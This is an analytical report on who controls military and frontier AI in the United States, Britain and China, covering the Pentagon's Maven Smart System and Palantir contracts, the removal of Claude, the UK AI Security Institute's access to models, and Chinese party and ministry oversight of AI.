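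The NGA lost much of that share on 9 March 2026, when Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo that later leaked to several news organisations. He gave the NGA 30 days to hand oversight of the Smart System to CDAO, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Michael's directorate also took over approval of the system for military networks, and the Army became responsible for its contracts. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) adds that the directorate could change the memo's deadlines on Feinberg's behalf if the transfer threatened to disrupt the service.

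The NGA seems to have kept its image-recognition models. Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a history of Project Maven, told DefenseScoop that in theory nothing would change for the agency's own Maven programme (*Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, 2026). If so, CDAO now runs the platform but still relies on an intelligence agency for some of what appears on it.

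This is a clear case of a ministry taking work away from a security agency. The NGA had expertise, data and formal authority over the system, and the department's second-ranking official removed much of that authority with one memo. But the agency may not have objected, since nobody has reported a dispute. Although the system has moved out of an intelligence agency, the people now in charge have intelligence backgrounds. Cameron Stanley, who heads CDAO, used to lead Project Maven in the intelligence office, and Colonel Molly Solsbury, whom the Pentagon recently appointed to direct the Smart System, once commanded a military intelligence brigade.

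### What the Maven Smart System does

The Smart System puts information from many sources on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, including drone video, radar and intelligence reports.

Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target in drone or satellite footage. After a user checks the image and enters the target, the system ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike it by distance, fuel and time needed. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result. Stanley says people previously had to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

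In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting team from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Stanley said in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) that the system helped American forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day. These figures measure speed and volume, not how often the system identified a target correctly. Palantir says people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

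Language models connect to the Smart System through another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). In a 2023 demonstration, an analyst asks AIP about the battlefield in plain English. AIP uses a language model to answer and suggest plans, and the analyst can act on a plan in the same window. AIP can also pass detections from drones or other companies' software to the model, so that users can ask about them. Palantir also provides tools for searching uploaded documents and for building AI assistants without writing code.

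Commercial customers can choose from a catalogue of language models, but on classified networks Claude was the only one available until 2026, under a partnership that Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024. Much of what an officer sees on the screen comes from Palantir, even when another firm's model writes the answer. The Pentagon can therefore change the model more easily without retraining everyone, but it relies on Palantir to connect the replacement.

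### Who decides what Maven should do

Units in the field set many of Maven's requirements. The 18th Airborne Corps tested the Smart System in repeated exercises, and several software companies changed their products in response. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a case study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes the result as user-driven innovation. An urgent request from a single large formation led Marine Corps headquarters to approve a system of this kind in March 2025. By August the service had bought a licence that gave the units it named unlimited access (the U.S. Marine Corps' *ANNOUNCEMENT OF MAVEN SMART SYSTEM LICENSING FOR MARINE CORPS*).

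Emelia Probasco of CSET thinks Maven succeeded because it had so little structure, and would have grown more slowly as a permanent programme. But a contractor that works directly with users can learn what they want before the office that pays for the system does. Palantir could then shape the requirements simply by suggesting what its software might do next.

Solsbury's office is supposed to bring the work together. Michael also had to consider whether Maven should move to a new office responsible for linking all the military's sensors, weapons and commanders. In August 2026, a Pentagon official said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) that the department was still evaluating its options. Anonymous sources complained in the same article that the department had disclosed very little about whether the system was working at scale across the regional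 commands.

### What the Pentagon has agreed to pay

| Date | Agreement or request | Value |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five-year contract covering five military commands | Up to $480 million |
| Later in 2024 | Further Maven award | About $100 million |
| May 2025 | Increase in the May 2024 contract | $795 million more, for a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion |
| July 2025 | Army enterprise agreement for Palantir's data and software | Up to $10 billion over ten years |
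| Spring 2026 | Budget request to widen access to Maven in fiscal 2027 | More than $1.5 billion |

The official notice of the May 2025 increase, which ClearanceJobs reprinted in *DEFENSE CONTRACTS VALUED AT $7.5 MILLION AND ABOVE*, confirms the $795 million and gives an expected end date of 28 May 2029. The government sets the actual funding with each order. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* puts the investment at $13 billion, but the article gives $1.3 billion, so the headline figure looks like a misplaced decimal point.

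The Army's agreement merged 75 Palantir contracts and covers much more than Maven. Feinberg ordered the department to move the Maven contracts into it, so adding the two ceilings together would probably count some money twice.

The fiscal 2027 request alone exceeds the ceiling for the whole five-year contract. Palantir would not necessarily receive all of the money, and Congress can refuse the request. CSIS gives a larger figure, $2.3 billion, which also includes a separate battle management system.

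Feinberg wanted Maven to become a "program of record" by the end of September 2026. This status gives a programme its own line in the defence budget and a place in the department's five-year spending plan. It is also a signal to the armed services to organise training and maintenance. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told DefenseScoop that Maven would be "in as permanent a position as a program can get". She also urged people to look at Palantir's political ties, because its chairman, Peter Thiel, is close to the vice president. But Maven's popularity with commanders could explain its growth without any political favour.

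### Buying from four AI firms

In 2025 the Pentagon made awards to four AI firms, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The combined $800 million was less than two-thirds of Palantir's ceiling for Maven alone. The equal ceilings looked like a safeguard against dependence, and in March 2026 Michael said of the four firms, "I want all of them", according to Fortune.

The Pentagon gave four companies equal awards but could not use their models interchangeably. In February 2026 the models from Google, OpenAI and xAI were still limited to unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Michael explained that connecting a model to a classified network takes far more work than running it on a public cloud. By September he was calling the reliance on a single model a mistake, regardless of the department's falling-out with Anthropic.

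The GenAI.mil portal, which opened in December 2025, is a more successful attempt to buy from several suppliers, since its users can now choose among models from those three firms. The Marine Corps lists GenAI.mil and Maven among six platforms that should save units from buying their own tools (the Semper Admin Portal's *Enterprise AI, Data, and Software Platforms*). Central purchasing avoids waste, but it gives units fewer reasons to try a smaller supplier.

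GenAI.mil is for unclassified work, so it could not replace Claude inside Maven. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account, partly because the portal could not connect to an email inbox or other software.

### How long it took to remove Claude

The 27 February ban on Anthropic's products gave the Pentagon six months to replace a model it relied on. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said at the time that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. A source told Military Times (*Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude*, 2026) that Palantir would also have to rebuild parts of the Smart System, because developers had used Anthropic's coding tool to create some of its workflows.

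Some staff delayed the change because they preferred Claude or expected the dispute to end. Others went back to Excel and did by hand the searches that Claude had been doing. The department also extended its deadline. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a memo dated 2 April that set a new 180-day period, ending on 29 September.

Michael said the department had completed about two-thirds of the move by June and about 90% by 10 September. On 5 October, a little over seven months after the ban, the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. This was 39 days later than Hegseth had first planned.

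Accounts conflict over whether Maven had stopped using Claude. On 10 September Michael said that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved to other models "months ago". But MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, which carries a BBC report, cites several people familiar with the matter who said that the military was still using Claude in late September, including against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven. Michael had a reason to make the change look easy, while some of the BBC's sources were contractors or former officials who may not have known the latest position. Palantir may also have finished its part of the work while some users kept their own tools built on Claude.

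The result counts against the strongest claims of lock-in to a particular model. The Pentagon replaced Claude during a war, much faster than Saunders estimated, although he may have meant a larger change. Michael claimed that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster than either ChatGPT or Claude.

But seven months is far longer than an ordinary office needs to switch models. The Pentagon had to finish contracts with the replacement firms and put their models on classified networks, and the switch would have been faster if it had done both before the dispute. A second approved model would also have reduced Anthropic's bargaining power during the negotiations, when an administration official admitted that competing models were "just behind" for specialised government work (Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026)).

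### Replacing Palantir would be harder

The removal of Claude is much weaker evidence of whether the Pentagon could replace Palantir. The model was one part of the Smart System, and the maps, data feeds and targeting tools around it stayed in place. Palantir had to connect the new models, so the change may even have increased the department's reliance on the company.

The government's own forces and agencies supply the drone video and intelligence reports, and the NGA produces image-recognition models, but sources disagree about who owns the platform. Stanley calls the Smart System "Palantir's software-as-a-service product", whereas UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*, relaying Defense News, says that the US government owns it. The official notice supports Stanley's account because it describes the purchase as software licences. It does not mention data rights, the terms that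 determine what a government may copy, alter or pass to another contractor.

A government that owns its data can still have trouble moving it to a new supplier. Suppose a command has connected 179 sources to the Smart System. A new supplier could receive the same sources but would have to reconnect each one and rebuild the steps by which users turn a detection into a strike. If the Pentagon has the right to copy those connections and steps, a competitor could do much of this work in advance. Otherwise, the competitor would start with little more than the raw data.

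Palantir answers that outside software can connect to its platform. In March 2026 it published examples in which the Smart System took in detections from another company's AI and from drone sensors. Such open interfaces make the outside products easier to replace, as long as Palantir does not favour its own, but they do not make the central platform easier to replace. Each product that connects to the platform gives users another reason to keep it.

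Maven also becomes harder to replace as more people use it, and its users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. Stanley said the Maven Smart System had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*), so the department may no longer have a working alternative. Army schools are building a standard course around Maven. The Marines now file their situation reports through a Maven app, and all their commands have been able to use the system since October. Their licence sets no limit on access, so extra users may cost little until the Marines have to renew it.

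A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that if Palantir made Maven the main platform for command and control, "that would lock them in for a decade." This is one person's estimate, and nobody has published a plan or a cost for replacing the platform. Google's departure in 2018 is a poor guide to how hard it would be to replace Palantir, because Maven had far fewer than 100,000 users then.

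### The replies from Palantir and the Pentagon

Palantir says its software is "model-agnostic", meaning it can work with models from different firms. The move away from Claude largely supports this claim, although Palantir had connected only one language model on classified networks before the ban forced it to add others.

Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British and European business, also denies that the company can cut off its customers. He said in October, in response to concerns about NATO's version of Maven, that there were "no kill switches" and that customers had "full operational control" (The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026)). He added that customers could run the software without Palantir's staff. If the same is true at the Pentagon, the company could not stop an operation by turning Maven off. It could still refuse to renew a licence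 or stop improving the product, but either would take longer to harm the Pentagon.

In April, the head of Germany's military cyber command ruled out buying Maven because he considered it unthinkable for a private firm's employees to have access to a national military database, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*. Mosley says customers decide whether Palantir's employees take part, and that any who do must be citizens of the customer's country with security clearances.

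The Pentagon says in its defence that it now has several frontier models and can switch between them. Michael predicted in March that the change would cause little disruption. His office also wants Congress to pay for data centres that the government would own and contractors would run, much like the nuclear weapons laboratories. The department cannot use commercial data centres to train models on classified data, so the new centres would give it more freedom to adapt models itself, but not ownership of Palantir's software.

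Feinberg argued that making Maven a permanent programme would bring rigorous testing and clear responsibility. A permanent office could also hire staff who understood the platform well enough to negotiate over data rights, which a loose group of enthusiastic users could not easily do. But permanence also makes Palantir's income more secure, so the Pentagon would have had more bargaining power if it had settled those rights first. It is not publicly known whether it did.

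Feinberg and Michael hold the legal authority over Maven, and used it to take control from the NGA. The Pentagon has more financial influence over Palantir than it had over Anthropic, because Palantir earns a large share of its revenue from governments. The military also controls most of the data and has the system running on its own networks, but Palantir has the software and the engineers who know how its parts fit together. The Pentagon can therefore direct how its forces use Maven, but it cannot credibly threaten to leave Palantir until it has a tested alternative. It has until the contract ends in May 2029 to prepare one.

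## Britain's AI Security Institute, GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence

Britain's Ministry of Defence also buys software from Palantir, but a civilian body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tests frontier models for the British government. AISI works closely with the signals intelligence agency GCHQ but is not part of it. In the United States, by contrast, the White House gave the NSA the lead in judging how well models can hack.

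### From a taskforce to the Cabinet Office

The institute began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce and became the AI Safety Institute that November. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), a civilian ministry. In a UK Parliament transcript, the chair of a House of Lords committee remarked on its "continual name changes". DSIT renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

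The new name came with a stronger emphasis on security. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament listed the risks the staff would study, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. This remit is still wider than that of the American scheme, which focuses on hacking. The technology secretary also told the institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country, according to the UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute*.

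Andy Burnham abolished DSIT when he became prime minister in July 2026. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister and the cabinet, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The Institute of Directors' *After DSIT where does UK tech policy go from here* explains that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country on cyber defence, stayed inside GCHQ. Burnham could have merged AISI and the NCSC, but he kept frontier testing in a civilian ministry and moved it closer to himself.

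The move carried a risk for an institute that depends on scarce specialists. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*

### Ties to GCHQ, the Home Office and the defence laboratories

AISI's partners include the NCSC and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence. AISI's criminal misuse team works with the Home Office, the interior ministry, as the UK government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. AISI is also a partner in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which brings together GCHQ, the NCSC, the defence laboratory, two ministries and several universities. The government gave the AI security laboratory an initial £8.22 million, Brian Sims reported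 in Security Matters magazine.

Staff also move between these bodies. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) listed Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, as its interim director. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led a team at OpenAI and was also the prime minister's AI adviser. Other senior staff came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This resembles Evans's "embedded autonomy", in which officials learn from an industry without working for it. Unlike NIST when it accepted the NSA's random-number generator, AISI has enough in-house experts to judge what the firms and GCHQ tell it.

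Critics have worried about both sets of ties. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* treated the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning towards military uses of frontier AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, was more concerned about the firms. In her letter to the AI minister, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing a public research agency, which she called "a clear conflict of interest".

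Outsiders know little about who sees the results AISI keeps secret. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute their latest models before release, as Google had. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government did not give a "running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If ministers will not name the models, outsiders will find it hard to learn which agencies read the reports, or whether GCHQ can ask AISI to hold back a flaw GCHQ wants to exploit. GCHQ has the same conflict between defence and spying as the NSA. Putting the testers outside GCHQ should reduce the problem, but does not remove it if GCHQ sees the results before the public does.

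### What the institute publishes

The Associated Press's comparison with CAISI implies that AISI receives around $80 million (about £60 million) a year. Figures from Gold imply a staff of about 90, while AISI claims to have more than 100 technical staff.

AISI has published findings on the same skills that the American scheme tests in secret. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* describes how AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos model and published an evaluation that supported the company's claims about the model's ability to carry out attacks in several stages. This gave sceptics less reason to dismiss Anthropic's warnings as publicity. In May the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* cited new research showing that AI's cyber skills were improving faster than ever. A bank can use such findings to decide how urgently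 to repair its systems.

AISI also gives away its testing software, Inspect. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent testers use it, including some in the United States. Other testers can therefore check a method even when AISI does not publish every result.

The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), gave its bluntest public warning on 30 November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human involvement. They wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence these would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,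 calls for global action*.

Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter, which supported his campaign for an international agreement on AI. The letter is therefore good evidence that a body with close ties to intelligence agencies can speak openly, but weaker evidence that it can publish against its minister's wishes. The Mythos evaluation has a similar limitation, because its findings matched the claims of the company that supplied the model. A report that embarrassed the government or a major supplier would be stronger evidence of AISI's independence.

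### Testing only with the firms' consent

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. According to Computer Weekly, MPs were concerned in 2024 by reports that it had failed to get some models for testing. Access later seemed to improve. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with both the Mythos and Fable models before their release (transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

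On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the AI Security Institute (AISI), though comparable American organisations did receive it. It was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relays a Financial Times report. British officials feared that American firms were becoming protectionist to please the Trump administration, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI later said that Anthropic had given nobody outside the United States early access, so the company does not seem to have singled out the institute.

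Without access before release, AISI can still test most models afterwards, as any customer could, and loses only the early warning. But Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to approved partners, so AISI could not simply buy access.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* attributes this to two anonymous sources, one of them a senior American official. It is not known whether the request came before Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1.

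On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers never confirmed that it had lost access more widely, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the same as the time between Politico's story and the Telegraph's report that access was back, but the real gap may have been longer. Narayan credited talks with the Americans, but the White House had reportedly asked only for a delay, so access may have returned because it had finished its own reviews. He warned that a country relying on somebody else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

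Relying on firms' consent could also make AISI cautious about what it publishes. Suppose it tests four of a firm's models each year and values each early test at 10 (the numbers are invented). Publishing a finding that embarrasses the firm would be worth 15 to the public, but the firm might then withhold its models for the next year, and AISI would lose 40. AISI should publish only if it thinks the chance of this is below 37.5%. With a legal right to test, it could publish without this worry.

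### Proposals to change the law

On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of a legal power to obtain models among ten gaps in Britain's protections. The MPs called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, they also wanted a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could demand independent checks, pause dangerous training and stop a release. Ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, using evidence from AISI.

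Keeping the regulator separate from AISI makes sense because AISI's scientists need engineers at AI firms to speak frankly, and the engineers would be less likely to do that if the scientists could ban their product. But the regulator would need enough experts to understand AISI's findings, or it would have to accept them on trust.

The government has promised less than this. In October Narayan proposed changes to a cyber security bill before the Lords. The changes might require reports of serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that the duty to report an incident might fall only on its victims. On 30 November Burnham announced a cabinet committee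 on AI, which he will chair. But he still only asked firms to be transparent and work with AISI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

Even a strong British law might not have ended September's dispute. It could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but could not cancel an American restriction. A firm given contradictory orders by the two governments would probably keep the model out of Britain, and the American market gives it good reason to obey Washington first. A law would help more when a firm withheld a model for its own reasons.

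Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest another way to reduce AISI's dependence on early access to models. AISI could help build a British industry of independent testers and study how to verify what AI systems are doing, which would keep it useful even without that access. This is a sensible precaution, but the government would not learn from it what upcoming models can do.

### The Ministry of Defence and Palantir

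AISI cannot compel anyone to supply the models it tests. The Ministry of Defence has a willing supplier, but one it would find hard to replace.

On 18 September 2025 the Defence Secretary, John Healey, signed a partnership with Palantir to develop AI for military planning and targeting. The UK government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation* put Palantir's potential investment in Britain at up to £1.5 billion, which is separate from what the ministry would pay the company. Palantir also planned to make Britain its European headquarters for defence and create up to 350 jobs, which gives the government another reason to keep the company satisfied.

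Three months later the Ministry of Defence announced that it would give Palantir a £240.6 million contract. The ministry's *UK5* (2025) describes licences and support for data analysis at several levels of secrecy, including for live operations. Palantir's systems in Britain would also work with those of NATO and other allies. *UK5* does not make clear which frontier models, if any, would run inside Palantir's systems.

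The ministry held no competition. According to Find a Tender, the government's procurement website, the ministry's legal grounds were that, for technical reasons, only Palantir could supply what it needed, and that changing the supplier of an existing service would cause disproportionate technical difficulties. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the ministry relied on a security and defence exemption, but the official record is better evidence.

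The second ground uses lock-in as a legal justification. It may well have been true, since rebuilding a working system during a period of military tension could be slow and dangerous, but each extension strengthens the same argument for the next one.

DIGIT also reports that Barnaby Kistruck, a former policy director at the ministry, went to work for Palantir. The ministry barred him from advising on bids for government contracts for 12 months after he left. Such a rule does not cover officials still in post who hope to join a supplier.

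Parliament learned about the award mainly from notices and written questions. When the Liberal Democrat MP Martin Wrigley asked why there had been no competition, the defence minister Luke Pollard cited the same two legal grounds, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD confirms Palantir contract was direct award*. MPs could see the price and the official reasons but had little way to check whether another company could have done the job.

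The National Audit Office, which audits government departments for Parliament, can see more because it has a legal right of access to their papers. It could ask whether the ministry had looked seriously for alternatives and whether the price was reasonable. But the law bars it from questioning the merits of a policy, so it could not object in principle to using Palantir's software for targeting.

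### What the Intelligence and Security Committee can reach

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) can examine secret work that other MPs cannot see. The prime minister nominates its members after consulting the leader of the opposition, as the Institute for Government's *The Intelligence and Security Committee* explains. The committee oversees GCHQ, the domestic and foreign intelligence services MI5 and MI6, Defence Intelligence, the National Cyber Force and three smaller bodies in the Cabinet Office and the Home Office, but it does not oversee AISI.

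The ISC can therefore ask GCHQ about its share of a joint project with AISI, but it has no clear right to question AISI about the rest. Similarly, it can examine how Defence Intelligence uses Palantir's software, but not the Ministry of Defence's whole agreement with the company. Extending the committee's remit to AISI might not need a new Act, because the prime minister and the committee can add security work to that remit through a memorandum of understanding.

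The ISC would also need enough staff to use any wider remit. In December 2025 it complained of the "long-standing inadequacy" of its governance, resources and remit in its *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025). By April 2026 the Cabinet Office had agreed to the extra money the committee wanted, according to Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026). But the ISC had to negotiate its budget with a ministry that contains some of the bodies it oversees.

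Ordinary committees can question AISI, though not always easily. Liam Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that the institute took almost two months to answer his committee's request for a meeting, then offered a date when members were away. The abolition of DSIT that July may explain part of the delay. In addition, Byrne's committee scrutinises the business department rather than the Cabinet Office, although Narayan is a minister in both.

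The prime minister has legal authority over AISI and GCHQ, and the government funds both. AISI has its own experts, and no known dispute suggests that GCHQ directs AISI's work. American firms control access to the models, and the White House can apparently persuade them to withhold access. The Ministry of Defence funds its Palantir contract and has legal authority over it, but says it would struggle to change supplier.

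## China's party bodies, ministries, armed forces and AI firms

Chinese developers must register their generative models with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and have them tested before offering them to the public, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute can test a new model only if the firm agrees. The Communist Party has formal authority over the CAC, the other ministries, the security agencies and the army, and so over every public body in a Chinese AI programme. Outsiders know much less about how these bodies settle disagreements.

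### Party commissions and ministries

Most Chinese ministries belong to the State Council, the country's cabinet, but they also take political direction from commissions of senior Party leaders. In 2023 the Party set up the Central Science and Technology Commission. MacroPolo's *The Technocracy* (2024) explains that the commission has decision-making authority at the level of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Party, and that the whole science ministry now serves as the commission's executive office.

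More than a year passed before the public learned that Ding Xuexiang led the commission, Zheng reports in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*. Ding, a vice-premier, had worked for nearly two decades as a researcher and administrator in materials science and in Shanghai's science bureaucracy. The Party has still not published a full list of members, though IGCC's *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission* reports that some ministries, including the Ministry of Natural Resources, have disclosed that they are members.

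Sheehan's mid-2026 guide, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, is the main source for the roles in the table below.

| Body | Who stands above it | Main role in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration (CAC) | A Party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff | Writes and enforces binding rules, registers models |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | The State Council, with ties to several top leaders | Plans the economy, coordinates AI policy |
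| Ministry of Science and Technology | Ding's Party commission | Long-term strategy, major research projects |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | The State Council, through a vice-premier | Industrial uses, standards, some testing |
| Ministry of Commerce | The State Council | Export controls |
| Ministry of State Security | The State Council on paper, Party security bodies in practice | Foreign intelligence, testing related to software flaws |
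| Central Military Commission | Xi, as chairman | Commands the armed forces |

After OpenAI released ChatGPT, China's leaders worried about the gap with the United States and apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, but they never announced this. Sheehan has heard that one of the NDRC's vice-chairs leads a working group for the purpose but could not confirm it.

The Defence Ministry mainly deals with foreign militaries and speaks for the army in public. The Party commands the army through the Central Military Commission, so a Chinese defence minister has far less power than an American one. The commission has its own departments for equipment and for science and technology. Xi also heads a separate Party commission on "military-civil fusion", the policy of using civilian technology and companies to strengthen the army, according to Asia Society's *Decoding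 Chinese Politics*.

Xi has shown that he can remove the army's most senior commanders. The Party expelled He Weidong, one of the military commission's two vice-chairmen, in October 2025 and put the other, Zhang Youxia, under investigation in January 2026. These cases also suggest that Xi did not trust his generals.

### Fragmented authoritarianism

In *Policy Making in China* (1988), the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg examined how the government made decisions about energy, including the Three Gorges Dam. They argued that power below the top leaders is divided among ministries and local governments, even though the system looks centralised. This view became known as fragmented authoritarianism. A ministry and a province have the same rank, so neither can give the other orders. A big project needs the cooperation of many bodies, and officials bargain until they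 agree or a senior leader steps in. Chongqing, for example, wanted a higher dam so that large ships could reach the city, but a higher dam would flood more land and displace more people.

If a plan needs the consent of six bodies, and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing (both numbers are invented), all six will agree only about 26% of the time. If a leader is willing to overrule up to two objectors, the plan goes ahead about 90% of the time. Whether a plan goes ahead therefore depends largely on the leader's attention, which no leader can give to every plan.

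Others argue that Xi has ended this bargaining by moving decisions from the State Council to Party commissions that he or his allies run. These commissions outrank ministries and can settle in one meeting issues that ministers of equal rank might negotiate for years.

The history of China's AI safety institute supports Lieberthal and Oksenberg's argument. In 2024 some Chinese experts urged the government to create an institute, partly so that China could join an international network of them. Sheehan was told that different parts of the bureaucracy competed to control it. The government eventually chose an association of existing organisations, which it launched at a summit in Paris in 2025. The association reportedly comes under the NDRC, but it is not clear that it has any power its members lacked. The arrangement looks like a compromise, reached because no part of the bureaucracy could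 win outright.

Local governments also seem to pursue their own AI projects. Enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, relaying the New York Times, describes a technology park outside Beijing where the municipal government gives firms free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars. In March 2025 investors backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Zhipu, a model developer based in Beijing. In October 2026 the Party leadership and the State Council issued joint guidelines that discouraged duplicative investment, according to VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*. The guidelines suggest that local governments were not already following a single plan.

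The commissions' supporters can point to how easily the leadership has reorganised powerful ministries. The science ministry lost its role managing research projects when it became the commission's office. In 2023 the CAC lost some of its power over data to a new administration under the NDRC, even though it had direct access to the Party's top leaders. But the new administration's first head came from the CAC, which Sheehan thinks may have been a political compromise.

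Both views are probably right about different decisions. The leaders can reassign a ministry's work or set a national goal, but nearly all of China's AI regulations come from the ministries, the NDRC and the CAC. The October guidelines likewise left the standards and their enforcement to government agencies. The science commission probably includes many of the ministers who would otherwise bargain elsewhere, so some of the bargaining may have moved into its meetings. If a ministry delayed or weakened a policy that Xi clearly wanted, that would be better evidence for fragmented authoritarianism than a quarrel over a new institute, which he may not have cared about.

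### What army contract notices show

The army publishes notices of some of its purchases. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a CSET study (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the army awarded in 2023 and 2024. The researchers found the notices with keyword searches, used language models to sort them and extract the details, and checked some of the results by hand. They counted drones, robots, virtual reality and data processing as well as language models, so most of these contracts may not involve frontier AI.

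The notices named 1,560 winners. McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts. If a subsidiary named its parent company, they counted its contracts as the parent's. They divided these suppliers into state-owned firms, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", companies that report no state ownership.

| Supplier | Contracts won | Share of contracts | Published value | Share of published value |
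|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned firms | About 410 | 26% | $242.9 million | 63% |
| Research institutions | 423 | 26% | $43.4 million | 11% |
| Nontraditional vendors | 764 | 48% | $100.8 million | 26% |

Newer vendors won the most contracts, but state-owned firms got most of the money because their contracts averaged about $747,000, compared with $170,000 for newer vendors. The top state-owned firm, China Electronics Technology Group, won 90 contracts, and the top newer vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20. The shares are calculated from the study's totals, and the number for state-owned firms is estimated from their average contract.

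Universities with no close ties to the defence sector also took part. Chin reports in *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* that Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 AI-related defence contracts in the two years, including work on drone swarms and tracking fast-moving targets.

McFaul and colleagues think the newer vendors' success may mean that China has brought some competition into an inefficient defence industry. All three groups won slightly over 60% of the contracts they bid for. But each notice lists only the three most competitive bids, so firms that often came fourth or lower look more successful than they were.

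The study cannot show what the army buys in secret, and secret contracts may be larger and more important. About a quarter of the notices gave no price, and the rest added up to $535.5 million over two years, less than half the ceiling of Palantir's Maven contract. China's military budget is several hundred billion dollars a year, so the notices probably cover only a small part of the military's AI work. Some vendors that report no state ownership almost certainly have hidden or informal ties to the state. The notices also record who won a contract but not whether the product worked or the army used it.

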